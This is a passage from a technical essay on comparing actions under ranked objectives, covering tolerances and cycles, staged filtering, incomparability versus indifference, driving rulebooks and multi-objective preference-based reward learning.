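In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. They were told that intellectual ability mattered most. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, estimated each one's tolerance, and built a series of applicant profiles in which adjacent profiles differed by less than that tolerance. Choices were intransitive in about 31% of the triples of applicants. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder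 predicted 30%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and one called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

Later researchers disputed the statistics. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, noted that the conclusion remained controversial. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, showed that majority choices can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive at every moment. Their example is a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. The professor therefore picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Regenwetter and colleagues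 re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies with a test that allows for such changes, and found violations of transitivity about as often as chance would produce them. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder.

So probably few people follow the rule. But a program that compares actions with a tolerance follows it every time, so the cycles are certain.

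### A cycle of three actions

Suppose safety ranks above progress, with a tolerance of 0.2 on safety and none on progress.

| Action | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 |
| b | 0.15 | 2 |
| c | 0.30 | 1 |

Actions a and b differ by 0.15 on safety, which is within the tolerance, so they are compared on progress, and a beats b. Actions b and c also differ by 0.15 on safety, and b beats c on progress. But c is safer than a by 0.30, which exceeds the tolerance, so c beats a. Each action loses to another, so the undominated set is empty, and an agent that kept switching to a better action would never stop.

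The cycle arises because a beats b despite a small loss on safety, and b beats c in the same way. One remedy is to ignore small gains but still count small losses. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) uses this idea in a setting where the lowest of a solution's objective values has priority, then the next lowest, and so on. Applied to ranked objectives, one action beats another if it is better by more than the tolerance on some objective and no worse at all on any higher one. This relation is transitive. In the example, c still beats a, but neither of the other pairs has a winner, so b and c are both unbeaten. However, progress can no longer make up for even a tiny loss of safety, and allowing that was the reason for introducing a tolerance. As a result, more pairs of actions have no winner.

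### Filtering in stages

Another remedy is to compare each action only with the best one remaining. The chooser takes the objectives in order of priority and, at each one, drops every action whose reward falls too far below the best. The permitted shortfall is called the *slack*, whereas a tolerance applies to the difference between any two actions. Manzini and Mariotti study this procedure as a model of human choice, partly because it still gives an answer when pairwise preferences form a cycle. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for learning agents, which pick at random among the actions that remain after the last objective.

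Action c has the best safety value, 0.30. With a slack of 0.2 on safety, a is eliminated and b stays. Comparing b and c on progress then eliminates c, leaving b. However, a is still preferred to b when the two are compared directly.

Filtering always leaves at least one action, because the best remaining action on each objective passes that stage. But the choice can now depend on actions the agent does not choose. Without c, a and b both pass the safety stage, and the agent chooses a because it scores higher on progress. Adding c changes the choice from a to b.

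This breaks the principle that economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that removing an option the chooser would not have picked should leave the choice unchanged. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a weaker form of the principle holds if there are finitely many options and filtering always ends with a single one. In any collection of menus, there is then at least one option whose removal never changes the choice from a menu that also contains a certain other option. In the example, a can be removed whenever c is on the menu.

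The dependence on c is reasonable if the 0.2 is the amount of safety that a designer will sacrifice relative to what is achievable, because c makes 0.30 achievable. It is a fault if the 0.2 reflects a belief that differences below 0.2 are unreal or unimportant, because c is then irrelevant to how a and b compare and its presence shouldn't change the choice between them.

Filtering can also keep an action that another action Pareto dominates. For example, it keeps an action earning (0.05, 1) along with one earning (0.20, 1), and an agent that picks between them at random may take the less safe one for no benefit. A final lexicographic comparison of the remaining actions, with no slack, prevents this.

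### Setting the tolerance

Having to choose a tolerance is a drawback. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes it as the main disadvantage of the approach, and gives 0.01 as an example value for normalised objectives.

One way to choose the tolerance is to base it on measurement error. Suppose each safety estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a tolerance of 0.14 would treat two equally safe actions as tied about 95% of the time. With more precise measurements, the tolerance could be smaller.

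A designer could instead base the tolerance on the smallest difference that matters. For the house buyer this might be a few hundred dollars, even though both prices are known to the cent. This tolerance can be very different from one based on measurement error. If the measurement error is larger than the smallest difference that matters, a tolerance wide enough to cover the error will also hide differences that matter. Only better estimates can solve that problem.

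Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance mainly to absorb errors during learning. Their proof that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions on any objective. They call this condition "quite strong", since a designer usually cannot know the limit in advance. Read literally, it also excludes exact ties, and without ties the lower objectives would never affect the choice. A larger tolerance allows losses that can add up over many steps, which matters when choosing between whole policies.

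A program can also set the tolerance from the data. La Cava and colleagues used the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. They compared this with fixed settings on a problem from a chemical distillation tower. When formulas with errors up to 50% above the best could survive, the search still typically used only one data point per choice. When formulas within a large fixed distance of the correct value could survive, nearly all of them did, and selection became close to random. The automatic settings avoided both failures. However, they make the tolerance depend on which options are present. For a, b and c, the median absolute deviation of safety is 0.15. Adding two actions with safety 0.9 and 1 doubles it to 0.30.

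Tolerances may also be proportional to the size of the values. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law of 1834, which suggests that the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the stimulus. A proportional tolerance is zero when the value is zero, which is awkward for rules where zero means full compliance. The optimisation program described in the *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) lets users set both an absolute and a proportional tolerance for some types of problem, and applies the larger. For driving, Abouelazm and colleagues put the value estimates for all objectives on a common scale before applying tolerances of 0.4 and 0.2.

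### Fixed bands

A chooser can also put each reward into a band and compare the bands. With safety bands from 0 up to 0.2 and from 0.2 up to 0.4, actions a and b fall in the lower band and c in the upper one. So c comes first, and a ranks ahead of b on progress. Cycles are impossible because the bands are numbered and the numbers are compared lexicographically. The order of any two actions doesn't depend on which others are available, as long as the bands stay fixed.

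The disadvantage is that an edge can separate two close values. Safety values of 0.19 and 0.21 fall in different bands although they differ by only 0.02, while 0 and 0.19 fall in the same band. If the designer places the edges without regard to the values, two values that differ by d fall in different bands of width w with probability d/w, for d up to w. For a difference of 0.02 and a width of 0.2, that is 10%. Moving the edges can also change which action is chosen. With edges at 0.12 and 0.32, b and c share a band above a, so b is chosen instead of c because it has the higher progress value.

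Under any transitive form of indifference, if a ties with b on safety and b ties with c, then a must tie with c. The same holds for a chain of small steps of any length, so its first and last actions must tie even if they differ greatly in safety. A chooser who wants to distinguish those two actions must therefore distinguish two neighbours somewhere in the chain.

Bands also discard differences that could be useful. The designer can recover them by adding the exact rewards as extra objectives ranked below all the others, where they break ties between actions whose bands all match. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never overturns an existing strict preference.

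Bands are easiest to defend when there is an independent reason for where their edges fall. The clearance objective in the lane case has two bands, separated by a set minimum distance. If the law sets that minimum at one metre, it justifies treating 0.99 and 1.01 metres differently. But if an engineer chose one metre because it is a round number, a two-centimetre difference can determine which path the car takes only because of that arbitrary choice.

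## Incomparability and how it differs from indifference

Four of the ten pairs of actions in the lane case have no winner. One is the indifferent pair, which consists of crossing the line and taking the mirror route. Each of the other three consists of passing within the lane and one of the crossing routes. Passing within the lane is better on lane keeping but worse on clearance, and neither objective ranks above the other. The two actions in each of these three pairs are therefore *incomparable*, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

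### The four possible relations

Whether a is at least as good as b, and whether b is at least as good as a, are separate yes-or-no questions. Their answers combine in four ways:

| | b is at least as good as a | b is not at least as good as a |
|---|---|---|
| **a is at least as good as b** | Indifferent | a dominates b |
| **a is not at least as good as b** | b dominates a | Incomparable |

For any relation, transitive or not, every pair of actions falls into exactly one of the four cases. *Binary relations and preference modelling* (Bouyssou and Vincke, 2007) calls these cases "exhaustive and mutually exclusive".

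In decision analysis, a *preference structure* is a set of relations that sorts every pair in this way. The traditional structures contain only strict preference and indifference (Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, *Preference Modelling*, 2003), so any pair without a strict preference counts as indifferent. In 1985, Marc Roubens and Philippe Vincke described structures with incomparability as a third relation. Each familiar kind of order then has a partial version, which for a total preorder is a preorder.

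The relation between two actions depends on the top-ranked objectives among those on which their reward vectors differ. If one action is better on all of these top-ranked objectives, it dominates the other. If each action is better on at least one of them, the actions are incomparable. If the vectors are identical, the actions are indifferent.

### Overlaps in the 2026 definitions

Abouelazm and colleagues define all three relations between actions, but a pair of actions can satisfy more than one of their definitions. They call two actions indifferent if neither dominates the other. They call two actions incomparable if one is better on some objective, the other is better on a second objective, and neither objective ranks above the other.

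Their definition of indifference covers every pair in which neither action dominates the other, including all incomparable pairs. Passing within the lane and crossing the line are therefore both indifferent and incomparable. This indifference is not transitive, and indifferent actions are not interchangeable. For example, passing within the lane would be indifferent to both crossing the line and crossing widely, yet crossing the line dominates crossing widely.

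Under their definitions, one action can dominate another and still be incomparable to it. Crossing the line dominates driving into the obstacle because it is better on safety, which ranks above everything else. But it is also better on clearance and worse on lane keeping, which are unranked against each other, so the two actions also count as incomparable. The definition of incomparability counts such a conflict even when a higher-ranked objective has already settled the comparison.

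Of the ten pairs in the lane case, six fit the definition of dominance, four fit indifference and six fit incomparability. These counts add up to sixteen because some pairs fit more than one definition.

The algorithm in the same paper handles these cases correctly. It goes through the objectives in priority order and uses a lower objective to compare two actions only if no higher objective has separated them. When one higher objective favours a and another favours b, it records a conflict that lower objectives can't change. A program that followed the written definition of indifference instead might use progress to choose between passing within the lane and crossing the line. Passing within the lane would win by 3 to 2, although it has less clearance and clearance ranks above progress.

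Two changes repair the definitions, with dominance taken to be rulebook dominance:

- Actions a and b are *indifferent* if their vectors are identical.
- Actions a and b are *incomparable* if their vectors differ and neither dominates the other.

The published condition is necessary for incomparability but not sufficient. It is necessary because any incomparable pair still has a gain on one objective and a loss on another, with neither objective outranking the other. The repair also works with single-winner dominance, but more pairs are then incomparable, such as the contractor's schedules x and z.

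### The small-improvement test

When nobody has written down the rewards and priorities, indifference and incomparability can look the same, because in both cases the chooser has no preference. Philosophers separate them with the *small-improvement test*, which compares two options, a and b, with a slightly better version of a called a⁺:

1. Neither a nor b is better than the other.
2. a⁺ is better than a.
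3. a⁺ is not better than b.
4. If a and b were equally good, anything better than a would also be better than b.

If a and b were equally good, then a⁺ would be better than b by premises 2 and 4, which contradicts premise 3. So a and b are not equally good, and by premise 1 they must be incomparable.

Suppose a shorter path raises progress for passing within the lane from 3 to 3.1. The new version dominates the old one but is still incomparable with crossing the line, because it still has less clearance and more lane keeping. If passing and crossing had been indifferent, the extra 0.1 would have made passing better. The mirror route and crossing the line are indifferent, so an extra 0.1 of progress for either one would make it better than the other. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* (2022), which studies how to assign students to schools, calls indifference a "knife edge" for this reason.

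Under ranked objectives, the rank of the improved objective matters more than the size of the improvement. Raising the progress value of passing from 3 to 3,000 would still leave passing incomparable with crossing the line. If safety had finer values than 0 and 1, a gain of 0.001 on safety would make passing dominate crossing the line. A single trial in which a⁺ beats b therefore doesn't prove that a and b were indifferent, since the improvement may have been on an objective that outranks those in conflict.

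Premise 4 assumes that indifference is transitive, so the test can mislead when the chooser uses a tolerance. For example, with a single objective and a tolerance of 0.2, a, b and a⁺ could have values 2, 2.15 and 2.3. Then neither a nor b is better than the other, a⁺ is better than a, and a⁺ is not better than b. The first three premises hold because b is too close to both a and a⁺ for the chooser to count it as different from either, even though there is only one objective and so no conflict between objectives.

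### Why incomparable actions are not interchangeable

Incomparability is not transitive. Crossing the line is incomparable with passing within the lane, and passing is incomparable with crossing widely, but crossing the line dominates crossing widely. Passing is also incomparable with the mirror route, but crossing the line and the mirror route are indifferent. So if a and b are incomparable, and b and c are too, we can't infer how a and c compare. An agent that chooses repeatedly and moves freely between incomparable actions can end up with one that its first choice dominates.

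Treating incomparability as a tie can even produce cycles. Imagine a fleet of three cars, each facing its own obstacle, and three plans for the fleet:

| Plan | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Cross the line | Pass within the lane | Cross widely |
| Y | Cross widely | Cross the line | Pass within the lane |
| Z | Pass within the lane | Cross widely | Cross the line |

Suppose one plan beats another if it is better for some car and *not worse* for the rest. Plan X is better than Y for car 1, and the two plans' actions are incomparable for the other two cars, so X beats Y. Likewise, Y beats Z because of car 2, and Z beats X because of car 3. If the rule instead requires a plan to be *at least as good* for the rest, the cycle disappears because none of the plans beats another.

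The philosopher Brian Hedden makes this point about the Pareto principle in ethics. Many famous writers state the principle with "not worse" where it should have "at least as good", and Hedden shows that the "not worse" version makes "better than" cyclic when some options are incomparable. Several influential arguments about population ethics and collective action depend on this version, and Hedden considers them unsound.

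### Philosophers on hard comparisons

Philosophers often use *incommensurable* for what decision analysts call incomparable, but they also use it for something close to a priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin applied the word to "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Trumping makes choices easier, since the higher value determines which action is better. Incomparability arises when no objective trumps those that favor the other action.

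Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal in value, and treated the result of the small-improvement test as the sign of incommensurability. On this view, the reasons for each option can leave the choice open. The main objection is that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that when a person finds neither option better, it may be indeterminate whether "better" applies to the pair. This is a serious problem for judgements about careers or works of art, but it doesn't affect the lane case, where the definitions give every pair a definite relation.

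Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that the two must then be incomparable. They may be *on a par*, which Chang regards as a fourth way of comparing them. Mozart and Michelangelo illustrate the argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from this sculptor to Michelangelo. If a small improvement in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

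In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that this works like the puzzle about removing grains of sand one by one from a heap. Each step seems harmless only because "comparable" is vague.

Under ranked objectives, the step is false. Suppose lane keeping can take any value from 0 to 1, and crossing the line earns (1, 0, 1, 2) while another action earns (1, 0, 0, 3). Crossing the line dominates because it has better clearance. If the other action's lane keeping rises from 0 to 0.01, the two become incomparable. A very small change on one objective can therefore make comparable actions incomparable, so Chang's argument gives no reason to think that incomparable actions in a rulebook are on a par. Chang's view may still be right about artists, whose merits nobody has strictly ranked.

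Parity would divide the table's last cell rather than add a fifth, since that cell covers every pair in which neither is at least as good as the other. Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly keeps "incomparability" for a narrower relation, and points out that vectors of numbers might represent such options even though single numbers can't. Chang's later paper *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that intervals of value can't represent parity, and that parity affects which choices are rationally permissible in ways that incomparability does not.

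John Broome's 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* argues that these hard cases are vague rather than incomparable. If the open priority in the lane case is vague, each complete ranking is one way of making it precise. Passing within the lane is better than crossing the line under one ranking and worse under the other, so it is indeterminate which action is better. Each ranking still makes one of the actions better, so by the every-ranking test it is true that one of them is better. If the actions are incomparable, that claim is false.

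Broome supports the vague reading with a *collapsing principle*: if it is false that b is better than a, but not false that a is better than b, then a is better than b. This rules out vagueness at the edge of a zone of incomparable options, where "b is better" would be false and "a is better" indeterminate. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes the argument and gives a formal model that contains both incomparability and vagueness. For rulebooks, the better reading depends largely on why a pair of objectives is unranked. If the designer deliberately left the pair unranked, incomparability describes the result better, because the designer has made a definite decision. Broome's reading fits if the designer believes one objective matters more but can't say which.

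### Economists on incomplete preferences

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) dropped the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of options. Aumann showed that, under a continuity condition, preferences between gambles still have a utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have, so any option with the highest utility is undominated. A simple function of this kind for the lane case assigns 3 to crossing the line and to the mirror route, 2.5 to passing within the lane, 2 to crossing widely and 1 to driving into the obstacle.

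A higher score from such a function does not always mean a better action. Passing scores 2.5 and crossing widely scores 2, although the two are incomparable, and scores of 1.5 for passing and 2 for crossing widely would fit the relation equally well. Bouyssou and Vincke note that a set of functions can do better. In the lane case, two complete rankings, one putting lane keeping above clearance and the other putting clearance above lane keeping, together identify every relation exactly. The continuity condition is also restrictive, since strict priorities can violate it.

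A more recent objection concerns risk. Suppose two cars each meet an obstacle, the objectives of one car are unranked against those of the other, and "quick pass" means passing within the lane with progress of 3.1. A coin toss decides what the cars do:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Car 1 quick pass, car 2 pass | Both cross the line |
| Second gamble | Car 1 pass, car 2 cross the line | Car 1 cross the line, car 2 pass |

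The first gamble is better for car 1, because it replaces a pass with a quick pass. For car 2, both gambles give an equal chance of passing and crossing. The first gamble therefore seems better overall, even though neither of its possible results is better than either result of the second gamble. In each of these comparisons, at least one car's two outcomes are incomparable.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) proves a general version of this conflict for populations of people. The conflict involves Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some result of the first is better than some result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) derives a related conflict between Negative Dominance and Independence for a decision-maker whose options have several dimensions. Independence is the principle that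 mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. Only the 2024 paper uses its result to argue against incomplete rankings. The 2023 paper develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

A designer who accepts incomparability can reject Negative Dominance instead, and the example suggests a reason to do so. Car 1's advantage appears when heads is matched with heads, while car 2's tie appears when heads is matched with tails. Negative Dominance compares whole results, so it does not capture a benefit that is clear for each car separately. Rejecting it is still a real drawback, because the principle looks obvious until one constructs such a case.

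Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok asked in 2006 whether choices alone can reveal the difference between indifference and indecision. They consider every option a person is willing to choose from each menu. Indifferent options should be interchangeable across menus, but incomparable ones need not be. Someone who follows the lane priorities would accept either action when choosing between passing within the lane and crossing the line. They would also accept either when choosing between passing within the lane and crossing widely. But between crossing the line and crossing widely, they would accept only crossing the line. The person is therefore not indifferent between passing within the lane and crossing the line, because only crossing the line leads them to reject crossing widely.

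The main limitation, stated in *Matching with Incomplete Preferences*, is that choices can't distinguish indifference from incomparability if indifference need not be transitive. A chooser who ignores differences within some tolerance could accept the same actions from the same three menus, because passing is within that tolerance of both crossing routes. The method also needs a record of every acceptable option, but most data show only the option a person picked.

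### Where incomparability comes from

Two actions can be incomparable because the designer has not decided which of two objectives takes priority, such as lane keeping and clearance in the lane case. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful because it leaves the implementation free to settle details that the designer does not care about. The designer accepts either action but is not indifferent between them, although "does not care" suggests otherwise. A small gain in progress still doesn't make one action better than the other, as it would if the designer were indifferent.

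The two actions are also incomparable if the designer ranks lane keeping and clearance as equally important. The ranking is then complete, but it doesn't specify how much of one objective is worth how much of the other. The actions stay incomparable until the designer merges the objectives. Declaring a tie still commits the designer to more than leaving the objectives unranked does. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) makes the same point about ties between options in university admissions.

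*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires every two rules to be either ranked or equal in priority, because its planner gives up rules in stages, starting with the least important. This requirement would not remove incomparability if actions were compared objective by objective, because two equal rules can still favour different actions.

Missing knowledge can also prevent a comparison, but it is different from incomparability as defined here. Suppose a failed sensor leaves the car with no measurement of whether passing within the lane meets the clearance minimum. If it does, passing earns (1, 1, 1, 3) and dominates crossing the line; otherwise, the two actions are incomparable. Which relation holds depends on the missing measurement, and adding a priority can't supply it. Similarly, *Introducing Incomparability in Modeling* distinguishes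 incomparability from the incompleteness that arises when an analyst has not finished asking an expert for preferences.

Zhang, Bouadi and Martin (2017), in *Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty*, distinguish incomparability from indifference by letting people state a degree of belief in each of the four relations. In their example, Tony has never tasted a rambutan but thinks it looks like a lychee, and is 80% certain of preferring it to an apple. This uncertainty is different from being sure that neither fruit is better.

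A person may hesitate because they lack information or because their information is contradictory. Öztürk and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Anaxagoras is intelligent. Someone who has never heard the name can't answer, and neither can someone who has learned both that Anaxagoras is a Greek philosopher and that Anaxagoras is a dog. Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, distinguish missing information from contradictory information. Öztürk and colleagues report that a logic with four truth values can use this distinction to separate up to ten relations.

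*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) studies preferences over combinations of features and distinguishes two kinds of incomparability. Incomparability is *strong* if people have reported no preferences for some features, and *weak* if the preferences are known but nothing connects them. An analyst can often resolve weak incomparability by adding a connection, but resolving strong incomparability requires new information.

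### Three ways to refine a rulebook

Censi and colleagues define three ways to refine a rulebook and prove that each one preserves every existing strict preference between outcomes. In terms of rewards, if a dominated b before the refinement, a still dominates b afterwards.

**Adding a priority** means ranking two previously unranked objectives, or declaring them equal, without weakening any strict priority. If a dominates b, every objective on which a does worse ranks below some objective on which a does better. Those priorities remain, so a still dominates b. In the lane example, ranking lane keeping above clearance makes passing within the lane dominate all three crossing routes and leaves no incomparable pairs. Declaring the two equal changes nothing in this example, though it can in other rulebooks.

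A designer can merge equally ranked objectives into one, using a formula that rises whenever any of them rises, such as a sum with positive weights. If a dominates b, it still does after the merger. When the merged objectives include a top-ranked difference, a is better on all of them that differ, so it scores higher on the merged objective. Otherwise, a is better on some objective that ranks above them, and the merger can't overturn that. Merging can turn incomparability into dominance or indifference, depending on the formula. Adding a priority never creates indifference, because the vectors stay the same. A designer who ranks all objectives equally and merges them using positive weights gets an ordinary weighted sum, which Wongpiromsarn identifies as a special case of a rulebook.

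**Adding a lowest objective** can reduce indifference by breaking a tie, such as the one between crossing the line and the mirror route. It can't resolve incomparability, because the new objective ranks below the top-ranked conflict, which remains. Only the first two operations reduce incomparability.

An experiment with nuTonomy's planner shows how much the choice between ranking and merging can matter. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. It could either stay in its lane and hit a vehicle driving on the wrong side, or swerve and hit one in the opposite lane, which would be the car's fault.

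If the rules against the two kinds of collision are unranked, the options are incomparable. When the developers penalized both kinds equally, the planner swerved, because that gave the car more distance to brake and lowered the expected speed of impact. When they ranked at-fault collisions as worse, it stayed in the lane, even though that meant a faster impact. Both specifications refine the unranked one, but they rank the two outcomes in opposite ways, so neither refines the other. A designer who merges the rules early can't rank them later without reversing a preference.

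Adding an objective anywhere other than the bottom can also overturn preferences. Crossing the line dominates crossing widely only because of its progress. Suppose a new comfort objective favours crossing widely:

| Place of comfort in the priority order | Crossing the line against crossing widely |
|---|---|
| Above progress | Crossing widely dominates |
| Unranked against progress | Incomparable |
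| Below every other objective | Crossing the line still dominates |

Even a new objective ranked below safety can therefore undo a dominance result that rests on other objectives below safety. Censi and colleagues consider it generally safe to add new rules only at the bottom, because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will arise. But for a particular pair where a dominates b, a still dominates b if it is no worse on the new objective or is better on an objective that ranks above the new one. If comfort ranks below safety and is unranked against everything else, all four results against driving into the obstacle hold whatever the comfort values. The two results against crossing widely rest on progress alone, so they hold only if crossing widely is no more comfortable than the route that dominates it.

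## Learning the relations from people's judgements

Every comparison so far has started from known rewards and priorities. A designer who lacks them can infer them by showing people pairs of options and asking which is better. The usual way of doing this cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability.

### One score for each option

The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, gives each option a single score. If two options score u and v, a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u − v)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In reinforcement learning, the options are usually *trajectories*, which are sequences of an agent's states and actions, and the learned score serves as the reward.

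Suppose a person has to pick one of two paths in the lane case and picks at random whenever neither is better. Their choices will split 50:50 between crossing the line and the mirror route, and also between passing within the lane and crossing the line. The first pair is indifferent and the second is incomparable, but the model gives the two paths in each pair equal scores.

Collecting more comparisons reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. The person also picks passing over crossing widely half the time, so all three paths should score the same, yet the person always picks crossing the line over crossing widely. With equally many answers for each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that crossing the line beats passing 68% of the time (the true figure is 50%), passing beats crossing widely 68% of the time (also 50%), and crossing the line beats crossing widely 82% of the time (100%).

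In the thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (Politecnico di Milano), Bianconi (2025) argues that conflicting objectives call for a reward model with several dimensions. A single score either ranks two options or ties them, so it can't represent incomparability. Bianconi points out that people who compare a language model's responses judge conflicting qualities, such as completeness and brevity, but can only state a strict preference. Developers discard the incomparable pairs, which removes the evidence of where the objectives conflict.

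The number of dimensions needed is the order's *order dimension*, the smallest number of complete rankings that together reproduce the order. They reproduce it if one option is better than another exactly when every ranking places it higher. The lane case needs two rankings. The order dimension is hard to find in general, but it never exceeds the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable options, which a program can compute quickly.

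### Four possible answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the person give any of four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has a hidden vector of utilities, one per objective. The answer depends on the *utility difference* δ, the first trajectory's vector minus the second's. Each answer gets a score:

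| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of the entries of δ |
| Second is better | Minus half the sum of the entries of δ |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γD + β |

D measures how unevenly the advantage is spread over the objectives. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of δ and their mean. α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly unevenness counts as conflict. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With one objective, D is always zero, and ruling out the last two answers leaves the Bradley–Terry model.

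For two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½, the model gives these probabilities:

| δ | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (7, 1) | 83% | 0% | 4% | 13% |

For δ = (4, −4), the entries sum to zero, so both preference scores are zero. The deviations from the mean are 4 and −4, so D is √32, about 5.7, and the incomparability score is about 2.8. In the first two rows, "first" and "second" are equally likely, so keeping only those answers would give a 50:50 split in both. In general, discarding the last two answers leaves exactly a Bradley–Terry model whose single score is the sum of the utilities.

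### Why dispersion alone is not enough

D can be large even when the objectives don't conflict. In the last row of the table, the first trajectory is better on both objectives, but much better on one of them. If γ were 1 instead of ½, "incomparable" would be the most likely answer for that pair, at 55% compared with 43% for "first is better".

With many objectives, D can also be too small. Suppose one trajectory is better by x on five objectives and worse by x on the sixth. The preference score is 2x, but D is only about 1.83x, so with γ at 1 the model predicts a clear preference once x is large. Drago and colleagues require "incomparable" to be the most likely answer whenever large differences of equal size conflict, however many objectives are on each side. They prove that this requires γ to exceed a bound that grows with the number of objectives.

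The uneven case sets an upper bound on γ. If the first trajectory is better by x on one objective and equal on the rest, it Pareto dominates the second. This counts as a preference, however large x is, only if γD is at most x/2.

| Number of objectives | γ must be above | γ must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

No γ satisfies both limits when there are four or more objectives, because the limits meet at four and cross beyond that. The paper's own guarantee for dominated pairs also holds only for up to three objectives.

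Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any model that meets their requirements has a non-convex training loss, so a fitting program can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. In their own model, the loss is non-convex because "incomparable" has to be likely at both (x, −x) and (−x, x) for large x but unlikely at (0, 0), which puts a hump in the middle of the loss for that answer.

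### The experiments

An earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, used slightly different scores and compared the model with four older ones. In a simulated grid of 25 cells, an agent had to reach a target cell, reach the top row and stay away from obstacles. A simulated expert labelled each of 2,000 pairs of trajectories once. Of the older models, only Rao–Kupper and Davidson allow ties, so for Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller the researchers discarded ties as well as incomparable pairs.

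They then measured how far each model's answer probabilities were from the expert's on new pairs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

| Model | Incomparable pairs in training | Distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Discarded | 0.61 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller | Discarded | 0.61 |
| Rao–Kupper | Discarded | 0.40 |
| Rao–Kupper | Counted as ties | 0.46 |
| Davidson | Discarded | 0.40 |
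| Davidson | Counted as ties | 0.46 |
| New model | Kept | 0.04 |

The new model's lead is little evidence about people, because the simulated expert's answers came from that same model. The older models also couldn't predict "incomparable", so they lost points on every pair where the expert might give that answer. A more useful result is that, among the older models, counting incomparable pairs as ties did more harm than discarding them.

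The loss is non-convex, but its final value varied only modestly across 100 fits, by 0.1% when no answers were "incomparable" and by about 3% when 60% were.

The current version of the paper drops the comparison with older models and examines what the answers can reveal. Different utilities can produce the same answer probabilities. For example, δ = (7, 1) with γ = ½ gives the same four probabilities as δ = (10, −2) with γ = ¼. The first trajectory dominates the second when δ = (7, 1), but the two conflict when δ = (10, −2), and no number of answers can distinguish these cases. Someone therefore has to fix γ in advance, and that choice partly determines which trajectories count as dominated.

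With three objectives, the learned rewards can be mixtures of the true ones even if γ is known. In the grid, after 5,000 comparisons, part of the penalty for being near obstacles appeared in the other two learned rewards. With only the target and the top row as objectives, this did not happen, and the model recovered the target reward almost exactly. Mixing matters for ranked objectives because a designer who wants to put safety first has to know which learned reward represents safety. Asking people about each objective separately would help, but would require more questions.

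### Inferring the priorities

The four-answer model also doesn't represent priorities among objectives. It treats a gain on one objective and an equally large loss on another as a conflict, but a person who puts safety first may have no trouble choosing. If the objectives and their values are already known, one can instead infer the priorities from the answers.

Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, assume that a person compares options lexicographically, by an unknown ranking of their features. They keep every ranking that fits the person's judgements, not just the best-fitting one, and accept a conclusion only if it holds under all of them.

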